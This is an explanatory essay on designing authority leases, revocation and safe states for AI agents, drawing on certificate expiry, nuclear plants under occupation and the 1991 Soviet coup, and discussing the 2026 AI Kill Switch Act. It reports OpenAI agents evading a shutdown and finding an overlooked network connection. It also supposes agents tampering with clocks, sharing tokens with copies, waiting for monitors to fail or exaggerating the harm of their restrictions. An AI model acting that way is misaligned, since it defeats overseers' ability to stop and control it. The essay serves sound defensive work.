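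A certificate lets a web browser confirm that it has reached the real site and encrypt the connection. In *gov security falters during U.S. shutdown*, Netcraft, a British internet services company, counted more than 80 expired certificates on US government sites. FCW's *Dot-gov site security erodes during shutdown* (2019) dates that post to 10 January. About a week later, Netcraft put the number above 130 in *manufacturing.gov and White House security suffer under U.S. shutdown*. The affected sites included payment portals and remote login services for staff.

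The shutdown didn't cause every lapse. One Justice Department certificate had expired on 17 December, before the shutdown began, and Silicon UK's *US Government Shutdown Disrupts Security On .Gov Sites* reports only that the shutdown was "probably" to blame for the rest. The count is also hard to interpret without knowing how many certificates lapse in an ordinary month. Netcraft had also partly blamed an earlier shutdown for more than two hundred expired certificates, according to iTnews' *US govt left vulnerable by expired SSL certs*. Another shutdown, in October 2025, left CISA with only about a third of its staff at work (Stanford CIS, 2025).

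### Blocked pages and ignored warnings

When the certificates expired, browsers blocked a few sites, including manufacturing.gov and part of the White House's site, because they were on a built-in list of sites that must always have a secure connection. The browser hid the option to continue, so it failed closed. On most of the affected sites, visitors could click past a warning, which is close to failing open. One of these was a Berkeley Lab site with a login form, where anyone who ignored the warning risked giving a password to an eavesdropper.

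Blocking a site with an expired certificate can do harm, and so can letting visitors dismiss the warning. In *Tracing Soon-to-Expire Federal .gov Certificates with CT Monitors*, Fisher and McMillion, two engineers at the internet company Cloudflare, point out that people seeking help after a natural disaster might be unable to reach a government site. They also warn that people who get used to dismissing warnings on trusted sites will dismiss them on dangerous ones. Blocking seems right for a login page but wrong for a page of hurricane advice. Similarly, an AI agent that can only read a hospital's list of free beds can safely keep working for longer after its permission lapses than one that can change drug orders.

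Somebody has to make that choice before the lapse. Some sites tried to impose the strict rule themselves by sending an instruction with each page. Browsers ignore the instruction if it arrives with an expired certificate, so it protected only people who had visited the site before the certificate expired. A company that wants its agents to stop when their permissions lapse should likewise build the rule into the services the agents use, well in advance.

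Browsers enforced the expiry dates without any federal employee having to act. But the sites they blocked were harmless, because an expiry date stops everything that nobody renews, whether or not it is dangerous.

### How a lease works

The authority lease comes from work on shared computer files. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) define a lease as a contract that gives its holder specified rights over property for a limited time. In their example, a workstation fetches a program from a central server along with a ten-second lease on it. Five seconds later, the workstation can run its copy again without checking with the server. After ten seconds, it has to check, and the server can renew the lease or supply a newer version.

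If someone wants to install a new version in the meantime, the server requests approval from every leaseholder. A workstation that has crashed or lost its connection can't reply, but the server only has to wait until the lease runs out. Both machines have the end time from the start, so no further message is necessary. The Andrew file system, a rival design, relied on the server to notify workstations of changes. When a workstation lost contact with the server, it could go on using an out-of-date file for up to ten minutes.

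In one system that Gray and Cheriton analysed, ten-second leases produced only 4.5% more server traffic than leases that never ended. Short leases also make recovery easier. If a server crashes and loses its records, it can wait for the length of the longest lease it ever granted, by which time every lease will have expired.

Permissions that lapse are useful for stopping AI systems. If every copy of OpenAI's models had needed a one-hour lease in July 2026, the version that staff overlooked when they shut down the others would have lost its authority within an hour of its last renewal, without anyone having to list it.

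Gray and Cheriton assumed that computers might crash or lose contact but would not cheat. An AI agent might cheat, so it can't be trusted to stop using an expired lease. The service it acts on has to check that the lease is still valid, just as a browser checks a website's certificate.

### Short-lived permissions for agents

Companies already use many of the parts needed for permissions that lapse. Online services commonly give a program an access token, a string of characters that works like a temporary password. Tokens under OAuth, a widely used standard, typically last 15 to 60 minutes, according to *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026). GitHub, which stores software projects, can issue one-hour tokens restricted to named projects, according to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026). OpenAI's Control Room uses permissions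 that last about half a minute. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends time-limited credentials so that agents "don't operate in perpetuity".

Automatic privilege revocation, which ends a permission early when something goes wrong, is less mature. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists suitable triggers, including a leaked credential, a change of model and an abnormal pattern of requests. It also recommends a "suspended" state, which removes an agent's authority without deleting the agent or its records. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep running between tasks, found that only 72 dealt with authority. It found many ways to grant and check permissions but almost none to revoke them dynamically or let them expire. A standard method exists for cancelling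 a single token. A broader proposal, Global Token Revocation, was still a draft in February 2026, according to the references in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026).

Deochake, who works at the security company SentinelOne, built a prototype for agents that create other agents. Stopping the parent doesn't normally stop its children, because their tokens remain valid. In the prototype, the parent issues a signed "heartbeat" every ten seconds, and a child must show a recent one whenever it uses a service. The service can check the heartbeat with a stored key and its own clock, without contacting any other system. If the parent stops, its children lose access within about 40 seconds, even if the network has failed.

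In one test, Deochake stopped the parent of five agents. With one-hour tokens, the five made 175 more requests in the next 45 seconds. At that rate, they would have made about 14,000 by the time the tokens expired. With heartbeats, they made 48 requests in 12 seconds and then none. The agents were small and ran in a closed test environment, so the experiment shows that the mechanism works but not how well it would work on a large company's network. The mechanism also relies on someone else to notice the trouble and stop the parent.

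Forty-eight requests could still do a lot of damage. Parakhin (2026) calculates in *The Bureaucracy of Speed* that an agent could make about 6,000 unauthorised requests during a 60-second delay, or about 100 a second. A lease should therefore limit how much an agent can do as well as how long it can act. For example, it might expire after an hour or 200 actions, whichever comes first.

### Licences for chips

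Some proposals would apply leases to AI chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that unlock a set amount of computation. A chip that has used up its allowance shuts down or slows until its operator gets another licence. The licences are mainly meant to make smuggled or stolen chips less useful and to prevent unlicensed use, but a government could also use them to stop an AI system whose location it doesn't know.

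*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a version that manufacturers could deliver by updating the chips' built-in software. It estimates that existing chips with certain fairly common security features could support this within a year. One such feature is secure memory that keeps its contents without power, which presumably stops an operator from resetting the record of used licences. Attackers might get around the system, but perhaps only with expensive equipment and not reliably on thousands of chips. Both documents describe proposals, not licences in use.

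A licence that counts computation doesn't need an accurate clock, but how long it lasts depends on how hard the chip works. A licence for 30 days of work at full speed lasts 60 days at half speed. If the regulator refuses to renew it at a random moment, a chip at full speed can continue for 15 days on average, which is far too slow to stop a misbehaving agent. Yet the licence is also too short for a political crisis. If the regulator closed for 35 days, as parts of the US government did, every chip running at full speed would use up its licence before the office reopened. Slowing chips when their licences run out, instead of shutting them down, would make this less disastrous.

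### The arithmetic of a one-hour lease

Suppose an agent has a one-hour lease and renews it each time it runs out. Trouble starts at a random moment, and the renewal service refuses all requests from then on. The agent then keeps its authority for between 0 and 60 minutes, with an average of 30. If a monitor takes 15 minutes to notice the trouble and the refusals start only then, the average rises to 45 minutes and the maximum to 75.

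Now suppose the agents are behaving well but the renewal service breaks down for three hours. Every lease expires during the first hour, and the agents are out of action for two and a half hours on average. Some of them may be running a hospital's appointments or defending its network against the attack that caused the breakdown. An attacker could disable the defending agents by attacking the renewal service.

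Agents can renew early to survive short breakdowns, but then they have more time left when someone refuses a renewal.

| Length of lease | Renewed every | Authority left after a refusal | Longest breakdown that stops nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 0 to 60 minutes, average 30 | None |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 30 to 60 minutes, average 45 | 30 minutes |
| 4 hours | 30 minutes | 3.5 to 4 hours, average 3.75 | 3.5 hours |

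For every agent to keep its authority through a three-hour breakdown, every lease must always have at least three hours left. A misbehaving agent would then keep its authority for at least three hours after its renewal is refused. No choice of numbers avoids this, because the service checking the lease can detect only that no renewal has arrived, not whether the cause was a refusal or a breakdown.

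A company can improve on this by combining leases with revocation messages. It could issue four-hour leases and, when it wants to stop an agent, order every service to reject that agent immediately. The order normally stops the agent within seconds, and the lease matters only if the order doesn't get through. But orders are least likely to get through in a crisis, and an agent able to block them would have up to four hours to act.

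### Who renews

Fisher and McMillion recommend renewing website certificates automatically. Their employer offers that service, but the advice is sound, because a certificate mainly confirms who runs a site, and that doesn't change when staff are furloughed. An AI agent's lease, however, should depend on someone still watching the agent. If a timer renews the lease every hour whether or not anyone is watching, the agent effectively has permanent permission.

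Renewing every lease by hand isn't practical either. A thousand agents with one-hour leases need 24,000 renewals a day, which would take 200 hours at 30 seconds each. Few people would keep reading the requests carefully. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, but with a rate that high, many people were probably clicking out of habit. In a crisis, the approvers may also be unavailable.

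As a compromise, software can renew the short leases while a person renews a longer one that covers them all. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes five-minute tokens with a limit on the number of renewals. With a limit of 287, an agent could work for 24 hours before it needed a person's approval, and one person could approve a whole group of agents each morning. If nobody was there to approve them, the agents would stop within a day.

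The company still has to choose the longer period. One day is too short for an office that closes at weekends, but a week lets agents run for up to seven days without a human check. The choice also assumes people agree on who has the right to renew, which they may not after a coup. There are three ways to make the software's part of the job safer.

#### Evidence that monitoring works

The renewal service could require evidence that the agent's monitors are working before it renews a lease. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes similar permissions, which depend on attributes such as a current safety certification and end automatically if continuous checks fail. In a crisis, the evidence should be recent and hard to fake, such as the monitors' responses to planted examples of misconduct.

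Suppose the renewal service plants 20 examples of misconduct every hour and renews only if the monitor catches at least 16. A healthy monitor that catches 96% of misconduct will fail about one test in 1,000, or roughly once every six weeks. A damaged one that catches 50% will pass only about one test in 170. The test is quite good at telling the two monitors apart, provided that the planted examples look like real misconduct and the monitor can't tell they were planted.

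It would not reveal that nobody was reading the alerts, so the service could also require a person to have answered a test alert within, say, the last 12 hours. Both conditions will sometimes stop agents during a crisis. The hospital still loses its agents when that happens, but this is better than losing them because the renewal service has crashed, since an unmet condition means oversight really has failed.

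#### Several independent renewers

A company could instead run three renewal services in different places, with different staff and software, and require approval from any two. If each is unavailable 1% of the time, two or more will be unavailable at once about 0.03% of the time. This also protects against a corrupted service. If each has a 1% chance of wrongly approving an agent, the chance that two or more do so is also about 0.03%, compared with about 3% if one approval were enough.

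These figures depend on the services failing independently, and a crisis makes that less likely. If each of the three services is down 20% of the time but they still fail independently, two or more will be down at once about 10% of the time, only half as often as a single service. If they share a cloud provider or phone network, all three may go down together.

Deochake simulated a simpler kind of duplication, sending each heartbeat by two routes. When 10% of messages were lost, this reduced wrongful refusals from 0.15% to 0.01%. It helps with an unreliable network but not with a faulty or corrupted parent, because the same parent signs both copies. The simulation assumed that messages are lost independently, whereas a cut cable stops them all.

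#### Permissions that shrink in steps

An agent that misses a renewal doesn't have to lose all its permissions at once. Parkinson and colleagues propose that an agent always keep a small baseline of permissions and borrow others for a limited time, with shorter limits for more powerful permissions. Their suggested settings allow up to 60 minutes for permission to read and up to 20 for permission to write, and their weighting would allow less than seven minutes for administrative powers. They illustrate the idea with a short simulation and leave open whether it would work well in practice.

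A hospital could use a similar schedule for an agent that manages appointments:

| Time since the last renewal | What the agent may still do |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 minutes | All its normal work |
| 20 minutes to 3 hours | Add appointments, but not cancel or move them |
| 3 to 24 hours | Show staff the existing schedule |
| More than 24 hours | Nothing |

A three-hour breakdown would then be a nuisance rather than an emergency. If the renewals were missing because they had been refused, within 20 minutes the agent would lose the power to cancel appointments. The hospital wouldn't have to know whether it was facing a breakdown or a refusal, which makes this the most promising of the three approaches for ordinary work.

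Shrinking permissions suit cyber defence less well, because a defending agent needs its strongest powers during an attack and is not much use if it can't disconnect an infected computer. Such an agent would justify the expense of several renewers. As its permissions shrink, a hostile agent can also tell that it will soon lose its powers, and it might hurry to use them, as traders may before a long market closure. The baseline in the proposal never expires, so it has to be harmless even if the agent keeps it for months, which is why the hospital's schedule includes its last row.

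### Clocks, copies and unfinished work

A lease depends on an accurate clock. In Deochake's tests, setting a service's clock 30 seconds slow let agents continue for 70 seconds after their parent stopped, instead of 40. A fast clock shortened that time and could lock out agents that were behaving well. For longer leases, an uncorrected clock is usually accurate enough. Deochake gives a typical error of 1.7 seconds a day, which adds up to about a minute over a 35-day shutdown. That would ruin a 40-second limit but hardly affect a one-hour lease.

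Deliberate tampering is more worrying, because an agent that gained control of a service's clock could keep setting it back. The service should get the time from a source the agent can't reach. Deochake also tested numbered heartbeats, where the service accepts a heartbeat only if its number is higher than the last one received, so that the age of a heartbeat doesn't depend on the clock.

Most access tokens work for anyone who has them, so an agent could send its token to a copy of itself on another computer. The copy would still lose access when the token expired, unless it could obtain renewals. Deochake gave an attacker a child agent's key and a recent heartbeat, and the attacker lost access 13 seconds after the parent stopped. But an attacker with the parent's signing key could forge new heartbeats and keep access until someone told every service to reject that key.

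The key that signs renewals therefore needs the most protection. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keeping agents' keys in hardware, so that an agent can use a key but cannot copy it. The Cloud Security Alliance's tokens also work only with a matching private key, but the agent holds that key. Requiring the key protects against a thief who steals only the token, but does much less to stop an agent from sharing its own access.

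Finally, actions that an agent started before its lease expired may continue afterward. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a controller that successfully cancels a task, revokes its token and confirms that the program has exited. However, a message from the agent is already waiting in another company's queue, and a program there later acts on it. Scheduled jobs, and credentials that the agent gave to others, can also remain active after the agent has stopped.

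Zhu and Wang propose checking authority again when an action takes effect. In their tests, neither cancelling a task nor retiring the agent's authority centrally stopped an action the task had already scheduled. The action was blocked only when the service carrying it out also refused requests made under the old authority. Suppose an agent schedules a payment on Friday for Sunday night, and the agent's lease expires on Saturday. If the bank checks the lease only on Friday, the payment will go through. The bank should check again on Sunday, which it can do only if it knows about the lease.

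Blocking everything an agent started could also interrupt legitimate work. If two departments share an agent and one withdraws its permission, the other may still want the agent to continue. Zhu and Wang would let the agent continue only with work that the remaining department has independently authorised.

For some actions, a later check comes too late. As *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes, nobody can recall information once the recipient has it, and an agent can leak a file in seconds. Parkinson and colleagues recommend either forbidding such actions or requiring approval each time. Interrupting an action can also do harm. If an agent's lease expires after it has moved half of a ward's patient records to a new system, nurses may have to search both systems. The hospital could require the agent to check before starting that it has enough time to finish, or give it a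 few extra minutes in which it can only complete the transfer or undo it.

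## Ukrainian nuclear plants under occupation and safe states chosen in advance

When an AI agent loses its permissions, its owner needs a safe state to leave it in until people return. Nuclear engineers have long planned for a similar problem, because reactor fuel stays hot after the reactor stops. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine tested such plans at Chernobyl and Zaporizhzhia, where staff had to look after nuclear fuel under occupation.

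### Chernobyl in 2022

Russian troops took the Chernobyl site on 24 February 2022. Its last reactor had closed in 2000, but used fuel still lay in a cooling pool. The site's staff of about 210 technicians and guards stayed on duty for almost four weeks before colleagues could start to relieve them. In mid-March, Ukraine's nuclear regulator told the UN's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that staff had stopped repairing safety equipment, partly because they were exhausted. Counting the staff on duty would not have revealed the problem.

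On 8 March the IAEA reported that its equipment for monitoring nuclear material at Chernobyl had stopped sending data. The next day the site lost outside power, which stayed off for about five days. The IAEA saw no critical danger, because the old fuel gave off so little heat that the water in the pool could cool it without pumps. It could judge this from the age of the fuel and the amount of water, without live data.

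### Zaporizhzhia under military control

Zaporizhzhia, with six reactors, is Europe's largest nuclear plant. Its managers have been under a Russian commander's orders since 4 March 2022, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's chronology, *Ukraine*. By that August, Ukraine's regulator could no longer oversee safety there. Russian forces detained the plant's director that autumn, and the World Nuclear Association's *Ukraine* records that he did not return to his job.

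The Zaporizhzhia plant had about 11,500 staff before the war and 4,500 in February 2024, when its management barred workers still employed by Energoatom, the Ukrainian state company that used to run it. Ukrainian military intelligence claimed in autumn 2026 that only 1,450 were on site (UA.News' *All six power units at the Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant*), but Ukraine is at war with Russia and has reason to portray Russian management of the plant as dire.

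The IAEA lists a secure outside power supply among its seven conditions for nuclear safety in wartime. The Zaporizhzhia plant had ten power lines before the invasion and now depends on one. It had lost all outside power 12 times by 13 December 2025, according to the IAEA's *Update 333*, and 28 times by 25 November 2026. One outage lasted a month, from 23 September to 23 October 2025.

Each time the Zaporizhzhia plant lost external power, emergency diesel generators took over. *Outages Rising at Zaporizhzhia Power Plant* (Rostampour, 2026) reported that the plant had released no radiation and had not lost reactor cooling. But more than two-thirds of the radiation monitors outside the plant appeared to have stopped transmitting by July 2026, so people nearby would have had less warning of a leak.

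The most recent outage ended on 5 December 2026, after technicians repaired the line during the ninth local ceasefire arranged by the IAEA. Libnanews' *Zaporizhzhia*, citing Energoatom, and Report's *External power restored to Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant* (2026), citing the Russian nuclear company Rosatom, both confirm the reconnection. The plant still has no second line. Drones killed workers there on 30 October and 9 November, according to Kyiv Independent's *Localized ceasefire in effect for crucial Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant repairs*. The IAEA is trying to arrange escorted deliveries of diesel.

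### Coping time

Coping time is how long a plant can keep its fuel safe without its normal supplies. The US station-blackout rule of 1988 requires operators to show that a plant could survive for a set number of hours after losing both the grid and its emergency generators. The number depends on how many emergency generators the plant has, how reliable they are, how often outside power fails and how long it probably takes to restore. Regulators' guidance allows periods from two to 16 hours, and for most American plants the result was four or eight.

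Suppose a plant has to cope for four hours. For that long, its batteries must power the instruments and valves, it must have enough water to carry heat away from the fuel, and its equipment rooms must not overheat. If the batteries last eight hours but the water lasts three, the coping time is three hours and the plant doesn't meet the requirement.

The calculation assumes that somebody will restore power in time. In 2011, a tsunami flooded generators and batteries at Japan's Fukushima plant, and several reactors had no power for days. American regulators then told plants to prepare for a blackout of any length, using portable equipment on site at first and later equipment delivered from elsewhere, but a war can stop those deliveries.

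Zaporizhzhia has never had a full station blackout, but it has come close to running out of diesel. In July 2024 it had 1,300 cubic metres, enough for the ten days that Ukraine requires, and expected it could get more within two days. In 2026 fighting delayed a delivery planned for May. On 1 September, after more than 11 days on generators, the plant was about ten days from a possible blackout, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA concern over diesel supply for Zaporizhzhia generators* (2026). Four days later, the IAEA warned that a blackout was possible "within days" (Interfax-Ukraine's *Local ceasefire comes into force for ZNPP power line repairs*). The plant reported receiving 100 tonnes on 1 December, reportedly its first delivery since March (Xinhua's *9th local ceasefire takes effect at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, repairs completed*, 2026).

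Coping time also depends on how fast a plant uses its supplies. In October 2025 Zaporizhzhia was running eight generators and had fuel for more than ten days. In November 2026 it was running two, and again had fuel for more than ten days. If each generator burns about the same amount, the fuel stock could have fallen by three-quarters while the reported coping time stayed the same.

The fuel shortage also weakened an automatic safeguard. All available generators used to start automatically in an outage. Since 25 September 2026, only four of the 20 have done so, and staff must start the others, as The Insider's *На Запорожской АЭС не хватает дизеля для аварийных генераторов* reports. The change saves fuel but makes a plant that has lost most of its experienced workforce more dependent on the people who remain. A company short of computing power might make a similar trade by switching off some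 of its AI monitors.

### Cold shutdown as a safe state

Radioactive material in reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. A reactor that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power, like those at Zaporizhzhia, still makes roughly 200 megawatts just after shutdown and about 15 a day later. The chain reaction is stopped in both hot and cold shutdown, but in hot shutdown the cooling water remains hot and under pressure, while in cold shutdown it is below its normal boiling point.

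Zaporizhzhia's last working reactor stopped generating electricity on 11 September 2022. Staff cooled it down using power from a newly restored line, so even reaching the safe state required electricity that the war was making scarce. An operator who waits for the last line to fail may be too late to reach that state in an orderly way.

Cold shutdown gives staff much longer to cope with a loss of power. Greenpeace (2024), which campaigns against nuclear power, warned that Ukraine's nine operating reactors could suffer severe fuel damage within hours of losing power and cooling. At Zaporizhzhia in November 2026, staff could turn off all the reactors' heat-removal pumps to save diesel. World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) reports that the coolant warmed slowly and stayed within its limits, though staff would have to restart the pumps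 from time to time. Cold shutdown also reduced the need for water. After the Kakhovka dam was destroyed in June 2023 and the plant's reservoir drained, 11 new wells could supply enough for the six reactors and the used fuel.

Cold shutdown caused a different problem, because the site needed steam to treat its liquid radioactive waste. On 8 June 2023, Ukraine's regulator ordered the plant to keep all six reactors cold, but the plant's operators kept at least one hot for most of the next ten months to make steam and to heat the nearby town of Enerhodar, where most of the staff lived. The last reactor went into cold shutdown in April 2024, after the plant began installing diesel boilers to make the steam. If the boilers had been ready in 2022, the operators would have had less reason to keep a reactor hot in a war zone.

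Ukraine could not shut down every reactor, because homes and hospitals needed the electricity. Its other plants kept running but reduced their output when attacks threatened the grid, as all of them did in November 2024. They had more heat to remove than reactors in cold shutdown, but they could still supply electricity.

### Passive safety

Passive safety relies on gravity, evaporation and other physical effects instead of pumps or human action. In many reactors, electromagnets hold up the control rods, which absorb the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. If the power fails, the rods fall into the core and stop the reaction. The fuel still needs cooling, because radioactive decay continues to produce heat. The AP1000, an American design, has a large tank of water above the reactor and should keep its fuel cool for three days without outside power or operators, but then somebody has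 to refill the tank.

Zaporizhzhia's staff added some passive protection in August 2026 by raising the water level in the used-fuel pools, which would give them more time before the water began to boil off (World Nuclear News, *Water levels to be increased in Zaporizhzhia's used fuel pools*, 2026). As an invented example, suppose a pool holds 1,000 tonnes of water at 30°C and the fuel heats it at 500 kilowatts. If no heat escapes, the water will boil after nearly seven days, or a little over eight with 1,200 tonnes. The extra water provides this protection without electricity or attention from staff, but it adds only about a day, and it could drain out if a shell cracked the pool.

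### How long an AI service can run unwatched

For an AI service, coping time is how long it may run without working oversight before it could do unacceptable harm. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to order supplies and can absorb $100,000 of bad orders. The agent's mistakes usually cost $1,000 a day, so the hospital might estimate a coping time of 100 days.

That is reasonable if the agent only makes its usual mistakes. But an agent that has been waiting for its overseers to leave could spend as much as its permissions allow. If the limit is $20,000 a day, the coping time is five days. Lowering the limit to $5,000 raises the coping time to 20 days. The hospital should use the shorter estimate unless it has good evidence about the agent's motives.

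The hospital also has to count the coping time from when oversight fails, which may be well before anyone notices. If the monitoring breaks on Friday evening and staff discover this on Monday morning, about half of the five days has gone. An authority lease can enforce this limit even if nobody has noticed the failure.

Moving to a safe state early matters for the same reason. If the hospital cuts the limit to $5,000 as soon as its reviewers leave, it can cope for 20 days. If it waits three days, the agent may already have wasted $60,000, and the remaining $40,000 will last only eight more days, for a total of 11. If the reviewers are away for two weeks, only the early change keeps the loss within what the hospital can absorb. A sensible trigger would be a partial loss of oversight, such as the absence of half the reviewers, because there would still be people to manage the change.

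### Choosing a safe state for an AI service

Stopping completely is a good safe state for an agent whose work can wait. For others, the owner has to compare the harm the agent could do with the harm of losing its work. The right answer will differ between services:

| Service | Harm from a full stop | Possible safe state | What people must still provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing software | Late work | Stopped, with its files saved | A check for jobs it had already scheduled |
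| Ordering hospital supplies | Shortages within days | Repeat orders of essentials, up to a daily limit | Someone to count what arrives |
| Answering questions about welfare benefits | Claimants miss payments | Approved answers only, with no power to change claims | A phone line for urgent cases |
| Balancing a power grid | Blackouts | Advice to human controllers, with no direct control | Enough trained controllers |

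The last column corresponds to the cooling that a shut-down reactor still needs. An electricity company that has let most of its controllers go can't safely switch the AI system to giving advice, even if its emergency plan calls for it. Just as Zaporizhzhia needed its boilers, the company needs to keep or train controllers before it can make the switch.

In read-only operation, an agent can look things up but not change them. This is safer than normal work, but the agent could still leak what it reads or give false information to tired staff who have no time to check it. The owner should also remove the agent's access to any records it doesn't need in the safe state.

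A safe state can also get worse over time. By March 2024, Ukraine's regulator estimated that 75% to 90% of the repairs due at Zaporizhzhia since the occupation were unfinished, depending on the reactor. The hospital's list of repeat orders would also go out of date as its patients' needs changed. The plan should set a deadline for a person to review the arrangement, and it should name who may end it, though rival authorities might dispute that person's right to decide.

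### Reactors don't plan

Unlike a reactor, an AI agent that wanted to defect could behave differently when its operators were tired, or wait for their monitoring to fail. A reactor's fuel also produces less heat with every month of shutdown, while the agent could use a month in a restricted state to learn how the restrictions work. It might also exaggerate the harm the restrictions were doing, so its owner needs other evidence of how much people depend on it.

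Engineers can calculate the heat in a spent fuel pool from the fuel's history, as the IAEA's judgement about Chernobyl shows, but nobody can use an AI model's age or training records to calculate how much harm it would do in ten unwatched days. The hospital therefore has to base its estimate on a spending limit outside the agent, and that estimate covers only harm that can be measured in money.

Passive safety is also harder to achieve with AI agents. A prepaid account with $5,000 in it cannot pay out $50,000, and a computer with no network connection cannot send a file over the internet. These protections work without anyone watching, and owners should use them where they can. But while the designer of a cooling pool has to allow for earthquakes and cracked pipes, the designer of these protections also has to allow for an agent that looks for ways around them. The agent might persuade a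 clerk to top up the account or find a network connection that everyone had overlooked, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

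## The Soviet coup of 1991, the US kill-switch bills of 2026 and the authority to stop AI

A plan for putting an AI system into a safe state has to specify who may order that state and who may end it. During a coup, two people may each claim that authority, and the one with the better claim may be detained.

On the afternoon of 18 August 1991, the KGB cut every telephone line at the Crimean holiday home of Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet president, including his link to the country's nuclear forces. It was acting for a group of senior officials, who then arrived to demand that he consent to a state of emergency. He refused, and they kept him in the house. The next morning they announced that he was ill and that the vice-president, Gennady Yanayev, had taken over. The coup collapsed on 21 August.

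### Three briefcases

The Soviet president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each had a briefcase linked to the nuclear command network. It let its holder follow a warning of attack and give permission to respond, but the launch orders had to come from the General Staff. The officers who looked after Gorbachev's briefcase lost their connection when he lost his, and they flew the briefcase back to Moscow the next day. The defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, was one of the plotters, and the chief of the General Staff was his subordinate.

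There is still disagreement about how dangerous this was. Soviet officials said afterwards that the weapons had stayed under reliable control. Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, believed that the General Staff had the technical means to launch without the president. He also reported that the commanders of the rocket forces, the navy and the air force had agreed among themselves to refuse any launch order from the plotters. If he was right, the last safeguard was three men's private judgement that orders arriving through the proper channel were not legitimate. Nobody is known to have tried to launch, so the coup never tested that safeguard.

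A rule requiring two of the three briefcases would have added little protection, because one plotter held the second and commanded the man who held the third. An AI oversight system that requires several signatures should therefore use signatories who don't report to one another.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union had also prepared for an attack that left no leader alive to give orders. Perimeter, a semi-automatic system that Western writers often call the Dead Hand, entered service in 1985. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear communications. In his account, leaders who feared an attack could switch Perimeter on in advance. The system then checked whether sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and whether it could still reach the General Staff. If there had been explosions and the General Staff did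 not respond, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets to fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to any surviving missiles.

Some writers describe Perimeter as fully automatic, but Yarynich maintained that the officers in the bunker made the final decision. It is also unclear how reliable the sensors were and what condition the system is in today, although the commander of Russia's rocket forces said in 2011 that it was still in service.

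Silence from the leadership was one of Perimeter's conditions for launching. An AI safeguard should instead restrict the system when its overseers fall silent. Perimeter also required advance permission and signs of explosions, because nobody can recall a missile. Silence alone would have been a dangerous trigger, since in Crimea it meant only that someone had cut the telephone lines. But people can put a restricted AI agent back to work the next day, so silence alone can be enough to restrict it, provided that the restricted state is safe.

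Yarynich defended Perimeter by arguing that it made a hasty launch less likely. A leader who sees what might be incoming missiles has only minutes to decide, and he may launch for fear of losing the chance. If retaliation will follow even after his death, he can wait to find out whether the warning is false. The argument also applies to AI, because an official who knows that AI agents will lose their permissions if the phones go down has less reason to shut them down right after the first bad report.

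### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that took Anthropic's two most powerful models offline, because the government had concluded that their guardrails could not prevent catastrophic cyber incidents. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, saw this as proof that the country needed a proper procedure. He argues that officials had to improvise with a trade tool that left them no options between doing nothing and a shutdown with worldwide effects.

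Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after a "covered incident". The secretary would have to act through the director of the cybersecurity agency CISA and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

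Any of four events would count as a covered incident:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

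The Act would apply to systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing at cloud prices, and to companies that earned at least $500 million from such a system in the previous year. These companies would have to keep the ability to stop the model from running, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down. They would also have to report covered incidents within 15 days. A company that received an emergency order would have to preserve the model and its records, tell users what to expect, and confirm that it had complied. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the government would get no switch of its own and no direct access to the company's servers.

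Complying could be difficult. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that no red button exists, because powerful AI systems run on many computers at once. Even when OpenAI itself wanted to stop models, it took until 29 July to find the last running version.

A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. That maximum is about 15 times the daily income from a system that earns $500 million a year, but about 15% of the daily income from one that earns $50 billion. A company with the larger income might decide to pay rather than comply.

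### What the Act leaves open

The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a power to slow or shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The text of the AI Kill Switch Act, however, would let the secretary use the emergency power only after determining that a covered incident has occurred. The secretary could still act before anyone is hurt, because a system that hides its actions from a monitor has already caused a covered incident.

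A more serious gap is that none of the four events counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face attack began inside such a test and used a model that OpenAI had not released. The secretary could argue that the test ended when the agents left OpenAI's network, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and a company's lawyers would surely point to that phrase. The secretary might have had no power over the incident that prompted the bill.

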